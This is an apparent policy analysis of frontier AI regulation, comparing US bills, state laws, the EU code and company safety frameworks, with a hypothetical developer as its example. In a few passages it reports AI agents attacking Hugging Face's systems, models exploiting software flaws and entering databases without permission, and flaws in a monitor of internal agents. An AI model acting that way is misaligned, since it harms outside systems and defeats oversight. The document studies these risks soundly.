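Larkmoor could still reply on 15 October that it intends to keep its old filter. The assessor would call that inadequate, and the Under Secretary would know by the end of the month. But the bill's fines of up to $1 million a day are for failing to hire an assessor, denying access, missing a report or misrepresenting something in one, and none is expressly for rejecting a recommendation. One clause mentions "corrective action obligations" as if developers had to carry out the recommendations. The government could try to build a case on that clause, but no clause states the duty. The Under Secretary could avoid this problem by writing a minimum requirement for filters into the regulations on safety plans.

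The list of finable violations also appears to contain a drafting mistake. It includes subsection (k), which gives state attorneys general a right to receive reports but imposes no duty on developers, and leaves out subsection (l), which requires developers to keep the evidence behind each assessment for five years.

The corrective orders in Trahan's revised bill would fill the gap between a recommendation, which Larkmoor can refuse, and an emergency order, which requires imminent danger. A problem like a weak filter falls into that gap. To be useful, a corrective order would need a deadline, a daily fine and a quick appeal. It would also need a standard, but the revised bill has "no binding federal safety standards", according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Without one, an official who ordered a better filter might struggle to prove in court how good it had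 to be.

### Emergency orders

Section 8 of the July text would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could issue a narrow order, such as one that stops Larkmoor from answering biology questions until a new filter is running but leaves the rest of the product on sale.

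The Secretary would start with a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgment. The developer must first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too close to wait. Suppose the Secretary serves an order on Larkmoor on 1 November 2029:

- Larkmoor has until 11 November to ask for a hearing.
- If it asks on the last day, the Secretary must decide by 11 December. At the hearing the government must hand over the information it relied on and show that "adequate evidence" supports the order.
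- The provisional order lapses on 16 December, 45 days after service, or seven days after the hearing decision if that is earlier. The Secretary cannot issue another on the same facts.
- To keep the restriction in force, the Secretary must issue a final order before then, with written findings. A final order dated 14 December would last 90 days, until 14 March 2030.

The Secretary could renew a final order any number of times, for up to 90 days each time, but each renewal would require a new finding based on current facts. Larkmoor could apply at any time to have the order lifted, and the Secretary would have 14 days to answer. Congress would have to be notified of every order within three days.

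Larkmoor could not challenge a provisional order in court until a final order replaced it, except on constitutional grounds. After that, it could sue only in the federal district court in Washington, which would give the case priority. The final order would stay in force during the case unless the court decided otherwise. The judge could overturn the order if it was arbitrary or unlawful, but not merely because the judge would have weighed the evidence differently.

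A company could therefore spend 45 days under an order that no judge had reviewed, and the official who issued the order would also decide the first appeal. If the order covered a training run and Larkmoor found no other work for its 100,000 chips, the idle time would cost $216 million. That loss seems acceptable when a model may be helping someone make a pathogen, but not when the evidence is thin.

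The bill's definition of imminence makes weak cases more likely. It defines an "imminent catastrophic risk" as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material *risk* of disaster. Read literally, this covers a present risk of a disaster that is years away. A court might well require the disaster to be closer, but Congress could remove the doubt by writing that requirement into the definition.

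Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who does so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years. The prison term probably matters more, because a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about $55 million a day and could afford the fine for some time.

The order would also cover fine-tuned versions of the model and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs, so Larkmoor could not avoid the order by renaming the model. But the order could not recall weights that other people had already downloaded.

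Section 8 would also limit the government, because its procedure would be the only way any federal official, including the President, could restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* describes the Trump administration as "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". Under the bill, officials would have to give written reasons, and a developer could sue if they bypassed the procedure. However, an official might avoid the procedure by giving a different reason for the restriction.

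### Customers, insurers and injured people

If Larkmoor ran a test late and nobody was hurt, a large customer could put more pressure on it than the attorney general could. A bank that spends $20 million a year on Larkmoor's models could require a clean audit in its contract, and losing the bank's business would cost Larkmoor more than six maximum Illinois fines. But the bank would have to read the whole audit report, not just the finding on substantial compliance.

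Governments are also customers, and OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework includes a "procurement gate", which would presumably make safety checks a condition of government contracts. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, objects that the gate and the blueprint's third-party audits both depend on methods that do not yet exist. A government buyer can at least check whether a company followed its own plan, since that does not require new methods.

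Insurers could charge more after a bad report or refuse cover until the company fixed its gateway. But they set prices from past claims, and there are none for a catastrophe caused by a frontier model. A large developer may also be able to do without insurance. Pressure from insurers will probably be weak for some years, and strongest on smaller developers.

Lawsuits would be far more expensive than fines, but only after someone had been harmed. If 60 people died and their families each won $10 million, Larkmoor would owe $600 million, 200 times the higher Illinois maximum fine. The Illinois Act gives the families no right to sue, so they would have to rely on ordinary negligence law. They could use the audit report to show that the company knew about the fault. If the auditor had warned about the gateway in March and an untested model caused the disaster in July, Larkmoor would have trouble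 arguing that the disaster was unforeseeable.

### Could a clean audit become a shield?

A clean report could help Larkmoor in the same lawsuit. Its lawyers would tell the jury that an independent expert had examined the company and found nothing wrong.

American negligence law usually treats compliance with a rule or an industry custom as evidence of care, but not proof. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios then, but the court held the owner liable. An AI developer could likewise be held liable even if it did what its own plan and its rivals' plans required.

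The risk of a liability shield comes from statutes that change this rule. An early version of California's SB 813 would have changed it, but the final law does not. The July text of the FRONTIER Act gives broad immunity to licensed assessors but none to developers. It also leaves generally applicable state laws in place, which should include negligence law.

A jury might still give a clean report too much weight. Larkmoor could have earned one even though the model behind its 5,000 agents was untested, and even a federal assessor could pass a model that lacked a cheap filter. Judges should tell juries what question the auditor answered. The Institute for Security and Technology argues against any blanket safe harbor, a rule that protects companies from suit if they meet set conditions, because it regards liability as the backstop for the other duties. That argument is clearly right for compliance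 audits.

### Federal preemption

Congress can override state AI laws, which is called preemption, but a president cannot do so alone. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Attorney General to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also directed the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state AI laws, and it threatened some states' broadband funding. The state laws stayed in force unless a court struck them down.

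The administration's attitude to AI risk then changed. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates the shift to April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's cyberattack abilities. In June, Trump signed another order inviting developers to submit frontier models for a voluntary 30-day review.

The same week, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released their draft Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the bill would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on their use and deployment. Trahan's office listed among the affected laws the frontier safety laws of California and New York and a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data.

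The draft met opposition on both sides. Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Bullock thought the draft was the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but that it did more harm than good because it displaced so much state law.

#### What the July clause would displace

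The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause was narrower, covering three subjects tied to catastrophic risk: what developers disclose, outside audits and verification, and incident reports. States could still regulate people who use AI, protect children and decide what their own agencies buy. A state that lost its audit law could still refuse to buy from a developer without a clean audit. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes AI auditing, welcomed the "narrower preemption" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. ARI was more reserved in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

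But the July clause has no end date, and its wording raises three problems.

It bars states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations". California has required safety plans since January 2026, so it could argue that its requirement is not new. Trahan's office named California's law as a target of the ban, but a court would start with the ban's wording.

The clause would also take effect before the federal duties meant to replace the state ones. If Congress had enacted the bill on 1 March 2027, states would have lost their power over safety plans that day, but no developer would have needed a federal plan until 1 March 2028. During that year, a company could have abandoned its plan without breaking state or federal law.

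The third problem is that a state ban on releasing dangerous models does not obviously fall under disclosure, auditing or incident reporting. Read literally, the bill would override California's mild requirement to publish a plan but still let the state prohibit a release. Of AB 1's provisions, it would probably block the resident evaluators but might not block the power to halt training.

States would keep a role in enforcement. A state attorney general who opted in would receive incident reports and assessments, and could sue for the federal fines of up to $1 million a day. If the US Attorney General sued over the same violation, the state's case would have to wait.

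### One national law or a federal minimum?

Obernolte and Trahan argued for "a clear national framework" in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). When Obernolte introduced the July bill, he said it would give developers "clear rules of the road", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

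The patchwork of state laws they want to avoid is still limited, since one plan with a 72-hour reporting deadline can probably satisfy all three states. Illinois also reduces duplication by letting its emergency management agency designate a federal law or guidance document as substantially equivalent. A developer that follows it then counts as complying with the state law.

The argument for national rules gets stronger if AB 1 passes and other states copy it. Three states could then each place evaluators inside Larkmoor, giving a thief more people near the model weights to try to recruit. Federal officials also know things about weapons and foreign spies that a state agency does not. And if California's rules in effect govern every model, people in the other 49 states live under rules they had no vote on.

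Defenders of state laws can answer that three states have enacted frontier safety laws and Congress has not. If Congress displaced those laws and a later administration neglected the federal one, nobody would be enforcing frontier safety rules. State laws also produce evidence that Congress could use to write a good federal law. Illinois will learn from its first audits whether auditors get the documents they need, and Congress would lose that evidence if it stopped the audits before they happened.

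The case for federal law displacing state law is strongest where several states each want to place people on site at the same company. It is weakest for publishing plans and reporting incidents, where complying with one more state adds little burden. In either case, state duties should end only when working federal duties replace them.

#### The November 2026 proposals

The newest federal proposals would leave stronger state laws in place. On 19 November, the day Trahan announced her revisions, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which includes safety plans, incident reporting, civil penalties and emergency powers. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Maloy, a Republican, said it left room for Utah and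 other states to set their own safeguards. The sponsors released draft text on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service.

The draft goes well beyond the FRONTIER Act. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use and before release. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation could also limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities.

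Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a government licence to release an advanced model, and independent organizations would do the evaluations. Hashim and colleagues point out that neither bill, nor Trahan's revised one, would displace stronger state laws, and call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

None of these proposals is law. In early December the SAFE AI Act was the only one with formal support from both parties. Trahan and Obernolte were still talking, but Obernolte had not signed on to Trahan's revised bill. Sponsors will have to introduce or reintroduce all of the proposals in the Congress that begins on 3 January 2027, when Democrats take control.

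The states would stay in charge for a while even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act quickly. The Secretary would get emergency powers almost at once, but most of the Act's other measures would start 18 months after enactment. If the Act became law on 1 March 2027, those measures would start on 1 September 2028, eight months after Illinois developers must start hiring auditors.

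## How legal duties compare with voluntary frameworks

Frontier developers also work under voluntary frameworks, which are safety policies they wrote themselves. A company can adopt or change such a framework even if no law requires it to have one. Legislators took the idea of the written safety plan from these documents. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act among the laws that built on them.

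### The Seoul commitments

Anthropic published the first voluntary framework in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Days later, on 21 May, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul hosted by the British and South Korean governments. The signatories included those three companies, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI.

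Each company promised to:

- set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards;
- explain how it would keep the risks below those thresholds;
- refrain from developing or deploying a model at all if it could not do so;
- explain how outsiders, if any, take part in assessing the risks;
- publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

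In the Seoul text, companies promised to stop in some circumstances. This goes further than the enacted state laws, which require a company to describe how it decides on a release but not to commit to stopping in any circumstances. But the Seoul text set no penalty for breaking the promise and appointed nobody to check compliance. By late 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks. xAI issued a draft in time for the Paris summit and promised a final version within three months, but took about six.

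### Anthropic and the promise to pause

Anthropic's first policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each would need, and it committed the company to pause development and deployment if it reached a level before the safeguards were ready, as GovAI recounts. All the Seoul signatories later made a similar commitment. Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

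Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For a model that could give someone with an undergraduate science degree significant help in making a biological weapon, Anthropic commits to keeping its protections at least as strong as they are now, including filters on dangerous requests and controls against theft of the weights. It recommends that every developer of such a model make "a strong argument" that the model will not make catastrophic misuse significantly more likely. Anthropic expects to meet that standard itself but doesn't guarantee it.

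The reason it gives is a collective action problem. If one careful developer pauses and the others continue, the least careful ones determine how fast the field moves, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models.

Two commitments to delay remain, both for "highly capable" models, which are those that cross the policy's threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic will delay development and deployment as needed if it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will also delay until its safeguards are as good as its competitors' if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained. Suppose Anthropic and two rivals reach the threshold in the same month, and one rival is careless. Neither commitment applies, because Anthropic has no lead and not every competitor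 is safe. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but such wording creates hardly any obligation in a legal plan either.

The policy became more demanding on outside review. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering its released models and the riskiest models it uses internally. If a report covers a highly capable model and the redactions would prevent a reader from judging the conclusion, at least one outside reviewer must get a nearly complete copy and publish comments, including on the redactions. Neither the reviewer nor the individuals who do the work may have a financial interest in Anthropic. The restriction on individuals is stricter than the Illinois rule for auditors' staff. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must approve the choice of reviewer.

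Anthropic also commissions a third party about once a year to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. This resembles the Illinois compliance audit, but Anthropic does not promise to publish the result.

The policy has had nine versions in less than three years, five of them in 2026. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, who oversees the policy, propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Anthropic publishes each version with a list of changes by the day it takes effect. The state laws require less notice, since a company may change a plan the law requires up to 30 days before publishing the new text.

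### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The new version tracks the dangers of biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself, and sets two capability thresholds for each. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it could make an existing route to severe harm easier, and it then needs sufficient safeguards before release. It reaches the "Critical" threshold if it could open a new route, and it then needs safeguards during development as well. OpenAI committed to halting further development of a Critical model until it had specified those safeguards.

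OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Illinois threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A company that prepared only for the disasters covered by its voluntary framework could overlook many that the law covers.

OpenAI's 2025 rewrite also removed persuasion from the tracked dangers and said that OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it would not meaningfully add to the danger. OpenAI also decides when a model warrants outside review. An internal advisory group advises on whether safeguards are sufficient, and the company's leadership decides.

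Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". The third version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, added one for models that could systematically change people's beliefs in high-stakes situations. Once a model reaches a level, the company writes a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, and reviews it before releasing the model externally. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, it extended that review to large-scale internal use. It may also tell governments about a model that poses an unmitigated danger, but it did not commit to an outside review of each model. Like the other two companies, it warned that its safeguards would protect society properly only if other developers adopted similar ones.

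### Do companies keep these promises?

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) scored 16 companies on an earlier set of eight promises, made to the Biden administration starting in 2023. Its detailed scoring guide gave points only for what each company had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over 50 percent. The average for protecting model weights was 17 percent. Eleven companies scored zero in that area, so the other five must have averaged about 54 percent.

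A company that scored zero may have guarded its weights well without saying so publicly. The study therefore measures whether outsiders can confirm that a company kept its promises, and they mostly can't do so for promises about security.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Lily Stelling, Malcolm Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the quality of the twelve voluntary frameworks published after the Seoul summit, using 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 percent, so much of the shortfall came from not adopting practices that at least one rival already used. Almost none of the frameworks quantified tolerable risk or specified the capabilities at which development would pause, although both were central to the Seoul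 commitments. The criteria suit nuclear plants and aircraft better than a technology with little accident history, but the lack of pause thresholds would be a serious gap under any criteria.

Neither study could observe what companies did in private, and the best evidence of that is sometimes a company's own admission. In October 2024, Anthropic listed four ways in which it had fallen short of its first policy. It had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and it had replaced some of the tests named in the policy without clearly updating the text. It had also run some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and had not designed the tests in one domain to establish the required safety margin. It judged that all four posed minimal risk, and it extended the testing interval to six months.

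Anthropic and Larkmoor were both late with a test. Anthropic disclosed its delay voluntarily, while Larkmoor's auditor had to discover the delay from the gateway logs. Nobody outside Anthropic could have learned of most of its four lapses if the company had not disclosed them. Anthropic also decided by itself that the lapses were minor and wrote the looser rule that followed.

In March 2025, Google made its Gemini 2.5 Pro model available and published the accompanying safety document about three weeks later. That August, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, which Google denied. If Google had released the same model in California a year later, it would have had to publish a report by the day of release and could have been fined for the delay.

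### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anyone can see whether a safety report came out on time, but checking its conclusions requires access to the company. Anthropic has given METR, an evaluation group, such access for several of its reports. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted report on whether the model Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage, and thought Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly. In a harsher review in May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and METR objected to its sample size, coarse questions and framing.

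These reviews count in favour of the voluntary system. Anthropic gave outside reviewers access although no law required it to, and the reviewers published their criticisms.

The largest review so far ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR committed the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is close to 140 days of work, compared with 18 for the three researchers who investigated OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in. METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the analysis.

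METR's access had limits. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received permission to try the unreleased models itself. Midway through, Anthropic withdrew a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion on it.

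#### What METR found

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times, and its team was not unanimous.

Part of the evidence was a composite of many benchmark scores, which had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95 percent confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). That interval covers uncertainty in each model's score but not in the choice of method. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 with other reasonable methods and fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models.

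METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current speed-up. In informal polls, staff reported a much larger effect on their own work, estimating on average that the best internal model made them 12 times faster. Brinsa points out that an experiment that takes an afternoon to set up may still have to wait for a training run.

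Readers have to take much of this on trust. The agreement allowed Anthropic to redact anything not already public, and allowed METR to say that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it redacted this material because publishing it could help other developers go faster.

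The reason is plausible, and it concerns safety as well as commercial interests, since publishing methods for faster AI research would speed up the race that Anthropic says it fears. But Anthropic decided what to keep secret and also gained from the secrecy. METR acknowledged that it might lose future access if it criticised redactions, and disclosed that one member of its team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict checked the member's work.

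#### The August risk report

METR also compared the public and private versions of what Anthropic wrote on the same subject in August. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under 2 and thought this was more likely too high than too low. However, Brinsa reports that it added, "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

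The difference mattered because the number in Anthropic's policy is two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that the company had already crossed its early warning threshold.

The state bans on misleading statements would probably not have covered this case. Anthropic's public sentence matched its central estimate, and the bans exempt reasonable statements made in good faith. The sentence left out Anthropic's uncertainty, and no one outside would have known that if METR had not read both versions.

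An Illinois auditor would have had firmer rights in some respects. Larkmoor could not cancel part of her audit halfway through, because the Act fixes the audit's scope, and she could demand the materials she reasonably needed. But the Illinois audit covers how a company divides its computing power only if the company's plan makes a promise about it. Larkmoor could also redact trade secrets from her report, much as Anthropic did from METR's. The law's main advantage here is that the auditor returns every year, even if the company disliked the last report.

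OpenAI has had outside reviewers too. Bot Mutiny reports that in a three-week exercise, METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, found vulnerabilities in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this.

### When Anthropic met its own threshold

Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which the company meets if it observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Doubling the rate means fitting two years of progress into one. If developers use three times as much computing power over a normal year and their methods become three times as efficient, the combined gain is ninefold. Two such years would produce an 81-fold gain, which would have to happen in a single year to meet the threshold. A rate 1.9 times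 the earlier one would produce about a 65-fold gain in a year, which is below the threshold.

In early November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR's assessment, it said it had met it. According to the filing, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company based the finding on expected future models and its overall pace, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Ajeya Cotra had already compared METR's findings with the text of the policy and concluded, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), that Anthropic had met the threshold. Cotra works at METR but was writing for herself and had not seen the unredacted report.

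Anthropic deserves credit for declaring an unwelcome result to investors, but it is less clear what the declaration obliges it to do. Its remaining promises to delay apply only if it has a clear lead or its competitors are all demonstrably safe. It must get a full outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a model that crosses the threshold. But in its 9 November safety document for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had written that it did not think the model crossed the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". So the company has met the threshold but, by its own account, none of its released models has. Read literally, the policy might not yet require the review.

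Anthropic has separately announced a plan that would do more. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company promises to embed evaluators from several organizations, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams, to verify safety practices and report incidents.

Anthropic also reworded the threshold before meeting it, in April and again in July 2026. The July change excluded the case where AI research tools help a great deal but overall progress stays level or slows because other factors are holding it back. There is a good argument for that, since the threshold is meant to catch progress that feeds on itself. But when a company alone defines a threshold, measures itself against it and decides what follows, an honest correction can look just like an evasion. An outside body that approved the wording in advance could tell the public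 whether a change was a correction or an evasion.

### The EU code: a voluntary way to meet a binding duty

Under the European Union's AI Act, providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act leaves the details to a code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission approved in the summer of 2025. A company may sign the code and use it to show that it is meeting its duties. A company that doesn't sign must show this some other way. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

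Under that chapter, a signatory writes a safety framework with measurable risk tiers for at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The framework must include at least one tier that the signatory's model has not reached and an estimate of when a future model will reach it. Larkmoor's vague clause on biology would not meet this requirement because it contains no tier. The signatory still chooses where to set the tiers, but it may continue with development, release or use only if it judges the risks acceptable under the framework, with a margin for error. If the risks are not acceptable, it must act, for example by adding safeguards or withholding the model.

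Before release, the company normally sends the EU's AI Office a model report that explains why the risks are acceptable and describes the tests and safeguards. A California plan or an Illinois audit does not necessarily contain an argument that a specific model's risks are acceptable.

Qualified outside evaluators must also test the model, with two exceptions. A company can skip them if it shows that the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. It can also skip them if it searched early, found nobody suitable and told the AI Office. The second exception makes sense in a young field, but a company might qualify for it because it offered fees too low, or too little time, to attract suitable evaluators.

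The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models or have experts do so, require a company to restrict or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, the maximum fine is $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for one violation. For signatories, the Commission intends to focus on whether they follow the code, and it may count their commitments in their favour when it sets a fine.

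The public sees less than the AI Office does. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. People who want to know whether a filter works must rely mostly on the AI Office, which has had its full powers for four months.

### SB 53's first year

California's law requires companies to publish a safety plan and follow it, but does not require an audit. Its first year is therefore a test of how companies behave when nobody routinely checks whether they follow their plans.

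A developer's legally required plan and its voluntary framework can be separate documents, so California has not made every company safety policy binding. Anthropic says in a footnote to its voluntary policy that it uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense, not as defined in any statute, and that it addresses laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks. The attorney general can enforce the promises in the SB 53 framework. Breaking a promise in the voluntary policy would not by itself violate the duty to follow the plan, although a materially false claim about catastrophic risk could still be illegal.

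The first prominent accusation came within six weeks, in February 2026, when The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI had treated the model as its first with High capability in cybersecurity, and the group read the framework as requiring safeguards against misalignment for such a model. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the requirement to apply only to models that could also act autonomously over long periods.

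In this dispute, disclosure allowed outsiders to compare a published promise with a published report and find a possible breach. But they could not establish what OpenAI had meant by the promise or what its internal tests of autonomy had found. An auditor could have asked OpenAI to explain the wording and provide the test results.

In a November 2026 Carnegie study, Ziosi and others note that some dangers that were hypothetical when the law passed have now been documented, including models that exploited unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without permission. They also call on California to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

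The best-known AI safety incident of the year, in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face's systems, may have fallen outside the main reporting duty in California's law. The law counts loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, and no one was hurt in the attack. OpenAI would have had to report it only if another part of the definition applied, such as the one on models that deceive their developers.

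The public record is also limited because the state's Office of Emergency Services need not publish its first summary of incident reports until 2027, and the reports themselves are exempt from public-records requests. The Carnegie group was better able to describe the choices California faces, such as which companies to cover and how to sort incoming reports, than to measure whether a year of SB 53 had made any model safer.

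Experts on these laws who have no connection to the companies are also hard to find. Ziosi and colleagues disclose that one member of their writing group has since joined Anthropic, another has joined the Office of Emergency Services, and one of their advisers now works at OpenAI. A state that wants independent assessors will recruit from the same small group, though these ties do not discredit the study.

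### Speed, expertise and candour

Voluntary frameworks work best when nobody yet knows what the rule should be, because companies can revise them quickly. Anthropic changed its policy five times in 2026, and one change let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review. New York's legislators took nine months to pass and amend one law, which still does not apply. Companies also identified some dangers before legislators did. Anthropic added a threshold for AI-assisted AI research in October 2024, while none of the three state definitions of catastrophic risk covers the automation of research as a danger in itself, though AB 1 would add it.

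A company may also set itself a goal that is too uncertain for a legislature to sensibly require. In February 2026 Anthropic committed to building an internal method for finding ways around its biological weapons filters that would match or beat all the participants in its public reward programme. It had only moderate confidence that this was possible. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met the goal on 6 October, almost three months early. Anthropic assessed its own work, but its lawyers would probably have advised a safer goal if missing this one had carried a $1 million fine.

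Legal penalties can also discourage candour. Anthropic faced some embarrassment when it admitted that it had run tests late, but a developer that published a similar list of lapses under the Illinois Act would give the attorney general evidence for a complaint against it. Legislators could preserve some of the incentive to disclose lapses by reducing penalties for those that a company promptly reports and fixes. None of the three state laws clearly provides for this.

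The case for law starts from the reason Anthropic gave for weakening its promise to pause. If careful developers cannot justify stopping while careless ones continue, better promises from the careful ones will not solve the problem, and only a rule that covers all developers can. Anthropic draws much the same conclusion in its policy, writing that the best way to carry out its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers.

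Voluntary promises are also weakest when they would matter most. A company has little to lose by pausing while it is far from its threshold, but much more once it has a valuable model and rivals close behind. It can still rewrite its policy at that point, as Anthropic did in February 2026, nine months before announcing that it had met a threshold. Anthropic gave its reasons openly, and they may have been right, but outsiders who had relied on the earlier promise had no say in the change and no remedy.

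A legal duty fixes this only if the company can't rewrite the standard as easily. California's law is closer to a voluntary framework than to the EU code in this respect, because a company can change its plan first and explain the change later. But the law does require a large developer to have a plan, follow the current version and tell the public when it changes the plan. By contrast, several Seoul signatories never published a framework.

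An audit adds a regular check on the facts, and a licence lets someone outside the company decide whether the model is safe enough. Each also makes the company slower to correct a bad rule, or leaves the correction to officials who may know less than its engineers. That is a reason to put requirements that go out of date slowly into statute, such as giving auditors access, keeping logs, publishing changes and specifying who may approve a lower threshold, and to let companies propose the tests.

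The table sets the systems side by side. The licensed row describes the kind of release licence that Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would create.

| System | Who sets the standard | Who can change it | Who checks | What outsiders see | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary (Anthropic's policy) | The company | The company's board, at any time | Reviewers the company selects | Risk reports and reviews, with the company's redactions | Reputation; no fine unless the company also breaks a law |
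| Disclosure-only (California; New York from 2027) | The company, under headings in the statute | The company, if it publishes a material change and its reasons within 30 days | State officials, with no routine audit | A redacted plan and a report on each new model | Up to $1 million; in New York, up to $3 million for a later violation |
| Code backed by law (EU) | The code's drafters and the Commission; the company sets its own risk tiers | EU institutions for the code; the company for its framework | The AI Office, and outside evaluators with exceptions | Summaries, where necessary to assess or reduce risk | Up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue, or €15 million if higher |
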